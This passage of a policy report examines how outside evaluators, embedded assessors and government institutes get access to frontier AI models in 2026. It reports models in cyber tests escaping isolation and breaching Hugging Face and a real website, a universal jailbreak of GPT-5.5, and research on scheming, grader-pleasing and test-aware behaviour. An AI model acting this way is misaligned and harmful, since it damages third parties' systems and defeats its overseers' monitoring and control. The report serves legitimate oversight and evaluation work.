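Most of the paper's real cases don't involve evaluators. In one, a former Google employee was charged with stealing trade secrets, and in another, OpenAI alleged that the Chinese developer DeepSeek distilled its models through the ordinary API. The closest case is Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave to approved outside researchers in 2023. The model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak shows that handing out copies of the weights is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence against letting evaluators query a model on the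 developer's machines. Once a model is on sale, any customer can attempt distillation or a jailbreak, so an evaluator with an ordinary account adds almost nothing to those risks.

### The incidents of July 2026

The matrix mainly covers what people might do with access to a model, but in July 2026 models themselves caused a breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls that isolated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. Many of the test tasks were extremely hard, and the models were looking for the answers elsewhere. The main cause was a research model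 that OpenAI had never planned to release.

OpenAI responded by further restricting access to model weights, more strictly isolating its test environments and requiring more monitoring. People who want developers to choose the testers can point out that evaluators often ask for a model like this one, capable and without its usual safeguards. If one of the best-funded AI companies could not contain such a model, a small nonprofit might do worse.

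Two outside testers had similar trouble that month, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. The AI Security Institute had given models internet access to make its exercise resemble a real attack, and in 19 cases the models went beyond what the institute had authorised. Two of these cases involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another company's models. At Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm, a configuration error connected a supposedly isolated exercise to the internet. The exercise's fictional target had the same name as a real website, and a model broke into that site.

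OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside testers, including how it identifies high-risk tests, when it agrees to internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects on isolation, monitoring and stopping a test. It also promised clearer procedures for reporting incidents. The institute had noticed the activity on 28 July but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, so reporting did need to improve. Under rules like these, evaluators would probably have to prepare more and make more requests that the developer can refuse.

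The incidents are weaker evidence on who should choose the testers. The most serious one happened during OpenAI's own testing, and its staff missed several warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. An OpenAI team had seen related behaviour as early as late May. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring chains of thought that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but it was not running on these tests. The AI Security Institute found the problem in its own test three days after the test began and contained it about an hour later. The two cases differ too much in scale to compare closely, but they give little reason to think that testing is always safer when developers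 host it.

Afterwards, OpenAI itself turned to two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They investigated why the models had behaved as they did and published their own report.

### When a restricted release restricts evaluation

A developer can also decide who evaluates a model by restricting access to it, even without a policy on evaluators. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software. The security case for this was reasonable, since defenders could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

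But a general release also lets anyone with an account test a model. Without one, outsiders needed Anthropic's invitation, and Anthropic was inviting organisations to repair software rather than to check its claims. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) had to rely on public evidence. It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. More outside testing might have shown this.

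Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on 9 June. Outsiders could now test it, but its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so testers might not get Fable 5's own answers on the most sensitive subjects.

OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan against limiting such systems to "a very small number of approved partners", because attackers will not wait. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets vetted security researchers use more permissive models. This offer is broader than Anthropic's was in April, but it covers only cybersecurity, as Hurel and colleagues note. A researcher testing whether a model deceives its users would still need a separate agreement.

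### Testing without handing over the model

The first recommendation in RUSI's summary of *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* is that security concerns should not "impede safety-critical evaluation". To address the risks, the paper proposes matching the controls to the type of access. Evaluators and developers have three main ways to do this without copying the weights to the evaluator's machines.

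Remote access is the best-tested option. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows that it can give an evaluator much more than ordinary customer access without letting them copy the weights. Some risk of theft remains, because someone could still use the model's answers for distillation, and detailed reasoning text may be especially useful for that. Remote access also doesn't give the evaluator white-box access.

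Evaluators can also work on the developer's premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among the arrangements for its embedded assessors, and OpenAI had tried on-site work before. On company machines, evaluators could study weights or internal documents and take away only what the developer had cleared. The method is practical, but neither OpenAI nor the RUSI paper gives figures on how many leaks it prevents. Evaluators also remember what they have read, so protecting trade secrets still depends on contracts and trust even when no files leave the building. Travel and long stays would be hardest for small groups.

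The third option is a secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that hides data and calculations even from the machine's operator. In principle, an evaluator could run private tests on private weights inside one, and the evaluator and developer would each see only the agreed results. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves for access to weights, but they report no trial in which an evaluator completed a frontier test inside one. Their matrix also lists side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a computer's timing or power use, and enclaves are not immune to these. Enclaves are promising, but nobody has yet shown that they work for a full evaluation of a frontier model.

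All three methods protect secrets, but none stops a model from attacking other systems during a test. Keeping the weights on OpenAI's servers would not have prevented the incident at Irregular, because the model acted through the tester's environment. Guarding against such attacks requires isolation, monitoring and a quick way to stop the run, whoever does the testing.

Even with better security, the developer would still decide what evaluators can check and when. Before the release of GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that got around the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own external testers had confirmed this. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not properly test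 the final version. The public therefore had to take OpenAI's word for the fix, although the institute was capable of checking it.

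## The case for giving evaluators the same access as employees

An evaluator already working inside OpenAI might have been able to check the company's fix to GPT-5.5 before release. Supporters of embedded assessments want outsiders to work inside developers in this way. GovAI, Apollo Research and the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluators, argue that many serious risks arise inside a developer before it releases a model, so outsiders who test only the finished model through an API will miss them.

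Apollo's main example is the Hugging Face incident, which testing just before launch could not have caught because it arose during OpenAI's internal tests. Apollo also worries about worse cases, in which a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) could run on company machines without the usual controls or tamper with its successor's training.

Other risks depend on how the company monitors its models and how staff respond to alerts. GovAI argues that outsiders can hardly judge this from documents and exported data, and need to see the live systems and talk to the people who run them.

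Testing a finished model also shows little about how training shaped it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that during reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), models can increasingly favour what a grader seems to want over what the user asked for. Researchers can see such a trend only with checkpoints from the same training run. The joint work also showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. An evaluator inside the company could compare test results with records of the model's ordinary work, which is less likely to look like a test.

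The argument that outside tests miss these risks is convincing, but embedded evaluators might not catch them either. OpenAI's own staff had full access and still missed the warnings before the Hugging Face breach. Apollo also has an interest in the outcome, since it wants to do this work.

### GovAI's seven design questions

"Employee-like access" is vague, because a company's employees do not all have the same access. Under GovAI's standard, evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the goals their developers intended. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks that evaluators get the same access as "highly privileged employees", with exceptions for customers' data.

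GovAI breaks the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions. Its recommendations concern the risks that arise when a developer uses AI internally, such as by letting AI agents do research or write code on company systems.

| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; security controls and permissions for those agents; model alignment | All of these, as a minimum |
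| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All of these, at the level of comparable employees |
| How long does an assessment last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with flexible periodic reviews as a stopgap |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after certain events, or unannounced | Continuously, plus targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
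| What terms apply? | Rights of access, security rules, independence, legal protection | Terms on all of these, agreed in advance |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or another oversight body |

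Outside evaluators normally have to persuade the developer that they need each thing they ask for. Under GovAI's proposal, the developer would grant any request unless it had a specific reason to refuse, and it would have to tell the evaluator that reason. The developer could still refuse requests, but evaluators could report a pattern of weak excuses.

GovAI prefers continuous assessment because models and safeguards change quickly, and because evaluators need to return to test whether fixes have worked. Quarterly reports are a compromise, and one could still come out after the model it describes had gone on sale, so the escalation route probably matters more for urgent problems. GovAI would make one senior employee formally accountable for the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an oversight body such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term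 Benefit Trust. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. As the practice matures, GovAI wants evaluators to report particularly serious problems to a government when the company's own bodies have failed to deal with them.

GovAI presents on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production as a precedent. It shows that outsiders can work among sensitive operations without stopping them. But the American rules GovAI cites for these industries are laws and regulations. An AI developer that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement, which a bank cannot do with its examinations.

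### How much confidence an audit can justify

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how far readers should trust an audit's conclusions, since access alone doesn't show this. An audit at a higher level needs more access and relies on fewer unverified claims.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them, and their conclusions mostly cover one system. Brundage and colleagues regard this as the best of current practice, as of January 2026, and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company instead of one product at a time. The paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers.

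AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, until auditors are examining the full range of the company's systems and procedures and accepting very few of its assumptions. At AAL-4, they could rule out "materially significant deception", such as the company showing them a specially prepared system. Neither level is feasible yet, and the paper calls for research and trials to make them feasible.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors' access include model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its compute, governance records and interviews with staff, in proportion to the level of the audit. Even deep access to the model would not be enough on its own for the higher levels, because a company might, for instance, have a well-behaved model but poor protection against theft. Brundage and colleagues also say that audit findings should expire when the conditions behind them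 change, which can happen within days or weeks.

The levels are useful mainly because they discourage companies from presenting a narrow review as a general certificate of safety. They don't yet specify who should decide what level an audit has reached. Brundage and colleagues suggest an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit whose standards the government would approve.

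### The assessments so far

METR did the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. According to GovAI, the exercise uncovered several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. The trial was very small and covered only part of one safeguard, but the company could use its findings.

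METR and Redwood Research carried out the next exercise at OpenAI in July and August, after the Hugging Face incident. They worked on site for six days but could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The task was much harder than the one in March, and the evaluators arrived after the damage was done. GovAI argues that an existing arrangement would have helped, because evaluators who already have contracts and know the systems can start sooner.

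The incident also drew more attention to the idea. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to host embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

Six days after Altman's promise, the AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the minimum conditions for such work. More than 100 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Besides independence and privileged access, they asked developers to bring in several organisations with different expertise and to let them say publicly where they disagree. They wanted evaluators to speak directly to the company's board, publish their methods and findings, and keep their funding and legal protection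 even if the findings are unflattering. They also wrote that embedded evaluation should complement, not replace, wider access for other researchers.

In October METR assessed how far AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. The assessment went beyond METR's March test of safeguards, and its result got much more public attention. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the finding as a significant speed-up in model development. The finding prompted calls for new regulation and concern that companies were approaching the point where AI could build more powerful AI by itself. An outsider with an ordinary account could hardly have studied this question. But readers had to take much of the assessment on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

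### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of any one agreement.

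| Assessor | Team and duration | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would detect this | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems, and some researchers |
| METR | Not announced | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints from that run, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records |
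| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one used only internally, with raw chains of thought; selected tests, many transcripts, and safety case documents |
| Goodfire | Not announced | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals, which Goodfire will analyse with its own software |

All four assessments deal with training or internal use, so they address the gap in ordinary testing before release. METR will choose its own priorities within the selected run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR test its monitors again.

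Unlike the rest, Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, although Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public will learn less from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

Apollo Research's pilot has the most explicit design. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more capable models. "Scheming" here means that a model covertly tries to undermine the controls on itself or its successors. The claims are that training did not reward scheming, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has never happened during internal use, and that the developer would notice the reasoning behind it.

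An outsider with API access could test only the claim about strong tests, and only on the versions the developer supplied. To check what training rewarded, an evaluator needs the training tasks, the rules for rewards and a series of checkpoints. Checking the claim about internal use requires logs from across the company. Even complete logs could not prove that scheming never happened, since a capable model might have hidden it, but a single clear case would disprove the claim. To judge whether OpenAI would notice scheming, Apollo needs to see the monitoring systems and what they have flagged.

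Transluce will be allowed to examine an internal-only model but not to publish results about it, so its public report will cover only released models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may therefore learn about a risk from an internal-only model that the public does not, and these are the models for which embedded access is supposed to help most.

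The pilots probably fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The assessors see much more non-public information than in an ordinary pre-release test, but nobody is assessing OpenAI as a whole. METR's first assessment covers one training run, and Transluce is reviewing one group of tests.

### Do the pilots meet the pledge?

Critics quickly compared these terms with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said staff who talk freely help evaluators find their blind spots. Apollo's agreement lets it speak with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

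Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction is reasonable in one respect, because an employee may be mistaken or speaking outside their field. But it gives OpenAI some control over the use of the informal knowledge that makes working inside a company valuable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

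Employees also need to feel safe speaking candidly. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* is an October letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies from Korbak, Wang and Balesni, written a week after the company fired them from its safety and alignment staff. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. They argued that the dismissals, and OpenAI's explanation of them, had left colleagues unsure what they could say and afraid to work closely with outside experts. This is their side of a dispute, and they acknowledge that other versions were circulating. But if employees do share that fear, a list of approved contacts will not help evaluators much.

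OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI said that assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

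Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, and he calls the four assessors credible, but he concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling a different set of promises, the White House Accord, and did not mention the September pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that the company may be retreating from that pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, although it and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027.

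The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the entire assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had gone public while the two sides were still negotiating. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, said OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it.

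Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo, judging the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment" and less than OpenAI had announced in November. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had already said the agreed terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that OpenAI may plan to widen the scope later, and the company's announcement divided Apollo's work into two stages. But OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first stage, which is hard to reconcile with access to part of one model's training. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could examine what that part of training rewarded but could say very little about the other claims. Chen did not specify in the published remarks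 what access OpenAI intended to give. Talks were continuing on 5 December.

The November terms did not meet GovAI's or the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for employee-like access. An employee assessing the same risks would not normally need approval for each new conversation with a colleague. OpenAI may still meet the pledge in a later phase, and the planned follow-up with Transluce will provide some evidence of whether it will.

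### Objections and replies

Hosting evaluators takes staff time. Employees have to arrange accounts, explain unfamiliar systems and review reports, and often these will be the same safety and security staff whose work the evaluators are checking. GovAI accepts that an assessment may slow or displace other work. It suggests a dedicated liaison at the company and standard contracts, so that the parties don't negotiate each one from scratch. These would reduce the burden on staff but not remove it, and continuous assessment would make it permanent. The March exercise is some evidence that the burden can be small, since one visitor found real weaknesses in three weeks.

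The risk to company secrets is probably the most serious practical objection. GovAI concedes that people working on site may see more sensitive information than remote testers, sometimes by accident. It proposes that companies vet and supervise evaluators, limit what they take away, keep them physically apart from unrelated operations, and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Apollo Research adds that an outsider can examine secret material and report only the conclusion, so the public benefits without seeing the details.

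Some of these protections work against the purpose of embedding. GovAI hopes that evaluators will come across problems nobody had thought to ask about, which is less likely if the company restricts them to an agreed scope. Readers who see only an evaluator's conclusion also have to trust the evaluator about the evidence behind it. Both compromises may be acceptable for the most sensitive material, but developers could easily overuse them.

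Companies may also fear that evaluators will find something embarrassing or illegal, which could lead to a lawsuit. GovAI proposes that companies and evaluators agree in advance on how to publish findings, what the company may redact, and what happens if a court demands the evaluators' records. For the public, the chance of discovering misconduct is one reason to favor this access.

Few organisations can currently do this work. METR took part in every assessment described here before November, and it is also one of OpenAI's four assessors. The people overlap too, since Balesni helped found Apollo before joining OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum calls the field of third-party assessment "relatively nascent" and stresses that internal teams know their systems best.

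Apollo agrees that developers have more context about their training runs than outsiders can build up. But it argues that detecting scheming takes additional skills that are not central to making a product, and that one outside group can develop them and spread the effort across several companies. Apollo says this only works if such assessments become normal practice. Relying on one group would also mean that a weakness in its methods could affect the results at every company it assesses. Having several evaluators at each developer, as the AI Evaluator Forum requests, would reduce that risk but require still more qualified people. Brundage and colleagues think the number of auditors needs to grow rapidly, but warn that rapid growth could turn audits into a box-ticking exercise.

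A more basic objection is that a company can truthfully announce that outsiders spent four months in its offices even if they looked at the wrong things or learned nothing. The announcement might then reassure customers and politicians more than the findings justify. Apollo Research's answer is to test specific claims, as it plans to do at OpenAI, and publish the results. Apollo warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about development.

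By this standard the record is still thin, and none of OpenAI's November pilots had produced a public report by early December. Transluce and Apollo have both kept the right to tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions, so readers should at least be able to recognise a narrow assessment, but neither organisation can make OpenAI widen it. Transluce may ask for more access during its six weeks and take a disagreement to executives or the Safety and Security Committee, but under the agreement OpenAI decides how much access it gets.

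## The case for government testing and legally required access

The main argument for giving governments a larger role is that they can pass laws requiring developers to provide more access, while private evaluators can only ask for it. Supporters also argue that public agencies can test better for some dangers because they have secret information that private testers lack.

The AI Security Institute makes this second argument in its account of its early work. To test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, evaluators need to know in detail how the attack would work and who might attempt it, and much of that information is highly sensitive. A nonprofit that hires a virologist still can't read intelligence reports about what a particular group has already tried. The argument is convincing for weapons and hacking, but much weaker for questions such as whether a model deceives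 its developer, where intelligence services have no obvious advantage.

A government can also buy its own compute. With enough chips, it can run open-weight models without asking anyone, but it still needs the developer's cooperation for closed models. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of both kinds and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent Chinese open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

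### How the government institutes get their models

The British institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has tested models since 2023. It cannot compel a company to share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026) and relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. Parliament would have to pass legislation to change that.

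Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it signed similar agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that the centre can evaluate models before and after release, and that developers "may" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so the most useful kind of access is allowed but not guaranteed.

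The public record of what either institute has received is incomplete. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers, both tested GPT-5's safeguards and its abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry. The Future of Life Institute also reports that the British institute got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, about a week before release. The British institute looked for signs of misalignment, including whether the model recognised that it was in a test. Anthropic says its outside evaluators work through an API with settings that prevent the company from storing their content.

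In these cases, the model stayed on machines the developer controlled, and the government testers received roughly the same access METR receives, though they may have known more about the threats. Some arrangements may secretly give government testers more access, particularly in the United States, where much of the newer testing is classified.

### GPT-5.5 and the limits of goodwill

The British institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 is the clearest example of the gaps in a voluntary arrangement. The institute judged GPT-5.5 the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. In one exercise, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted access to a model of similar ability that month, but OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests.

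Those safeguards therefore mattered a great deal. The institute had broken an earlier version of them but could not verify the final version before launch. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for that verification or to act on the result. Transformer concluded that no developer, including OpenAI, should be the one to decide whether such a model is safe to release.

A rule that outside testers who report a serious flaw must be able to test the fix before launch would probably have been enough to solve this particular problem, without giving a government the power to approve every release. The rule could delay launches, because developers often adjust safeguards until the last moment and each adjustment could require another round of testing.

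### The White House request of September 2026

Five months later, the US government, rather than a company, threatened the institute's access. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

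A senior American official gave two reasons: OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

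The official also said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. If so, it had not previously prevented the British institute from getting access. In April the institute tested GPT-5.5 before launch, and it was one of the few foreign organisations given access when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a selected group.

The administration had already taken more control over access that summer. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report, cites two people who said the White House was deciding which companies and other organizations could use the newest models. The White House had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases.

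The administration reversed its September request. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The interruption had lasted 17 days. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change and announced on 12 October that the institute would keep testing models before release. He said he was "very confident" about access to the latest models, but when pressed on how long the deal would last, he said that countries relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

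Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November that the institute could no longer take its privileged access for granted. They suggested it do more work that doesn't depend on early access, such as research on AI verification and support for British evaluation companies.

A British law might not have prevented the interruption. Legal powers work less well when a developer's home government is the obstacle than when the developer itself is reluctant. Parliament could fine a company that refused to provide a model, or stop it from selling the model in Britain, but Anthropic would then have had to choose between breaking British law and defying a request from its own government.

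### What the rules require

Governments have begun to include evaluator access in laws, codes and orders. The table compares four of these with the legislation Dario Amodei proposed in November 2026.

| Rule | Who gets access | How deep | Who pays | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Independent evaluators appointed by the developer | "Adequate" access, which can include internal activity, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards | The developer, which provides compute and engineering support | It breaks a voluntary commitment and must show in another way that it complies with the AI Act |
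| Article 92 of the EU's AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office, or independent experts it appoints | An API or other technical means, including source code | The Commission, for its own staff and experts | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor, every year from 2028 | Depends on the scope of the audit | Normally the developer, as with other audits | It breaks state law |
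| US Executive Order 14409 | National security agencies, followed by "trusted partners" | The model itself, for up to 30 days before those partners receive it | The agencies, for their own tests | No legal penalty |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside testers, including some who work inside the developer | Includes access from inside the company | Depends on the eventual law | Testing would be mandatory, and the government could block risky training |

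The EU code is the most specific about what evaluators should receive. It dates from July 2025 and gives developers of the most capable models a way to show they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. Besides access to the model, the evaluators should get its specifications, relevant training data and the results of earlier tests. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions without permission.

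The code has two exceptions. A developer does not need an outside evaluation if it has shown that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. Because so few groups are qualified, the second exception could apply often. The code's word "adequate" is also open to dispute. Its examples include access to the model's activations (its internal activity) and gradients (how changing its weights would alter its output). The unfiltered API versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that OpenAI and Google gave outsiders provide much less access than that, but both models came out too early to show how developers behave under the code.

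The Commission can use Article 92 without a company's signature, either when documents are not enough to judge whether a developer complies with the Act or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its request for access must state the reasons, a deadline and the possible fines. The power to enforce these rules took effect on 2 August 2026, and this is the only provision in the table that already lets a public body demand access to a frontier model and punish a refusal.

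This is still a power to investigate and does not establish routine testing before release. The Act also mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU. It might not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its American offices, and advocates of embedded assessments worry most about such models.

Illinois will instead require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the measure, SB 315, the first state law to do so. The governor signed it in July 2026. It takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin a year later. An audit need not include testing a model. In April, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, endorsed another Illinois bill under which auditors would verify that companies follow their own safety policies, Transformer reported. Auditors could do much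 of that by reading records and interviewing staff. Congress could also override state laws before the audits begin in 2028, as a proposal Representative Jay Obernolte was then preparing would have done.

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, gives independent evaluators no access. A group of national security agencies designs classified tests of hacking ability, and a model that exceeds a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to hand the model over for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so that nobody outside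 can catch a mistake. It also criticises the order for containing no criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

Participation is voluntary, but companies may find a request from the White House hard to refuse. The federal government is a large customer and has other means of pressure. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a separate dispute.

In early December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. They agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies may sign contracts quickly to meet the hiring deadline, but the public cannot yet tell what the auditors will be able to see.

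Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a legal requirement for outside testing and for evaluators inside companies. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, during which evaluators could study the risks of internal use. Amodei has an interest in the outcome because Anthropic has already promised to host evaluators and would have less to change than some of its competitors. The requirement would still bind Anthropic, which could no longer withdraw from that commitment.

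### Political control

If a government controls access, its political leaders may influence who tests a model and what the public learns. Recent events at the American centre support this concern. Its director was hired in April 2026 and fired within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now also runs the centre, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

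In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, whose office had made the September request about British testing. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. The AP story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), also reports that critics fear officials could alter or soften findings to please the technology industry.

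Defenders of the change reply that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That is plausible, because an office can't do much with its findings if few people in government listen to it. No evidence has emerged that anyone changed a result, but the centre has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone did.

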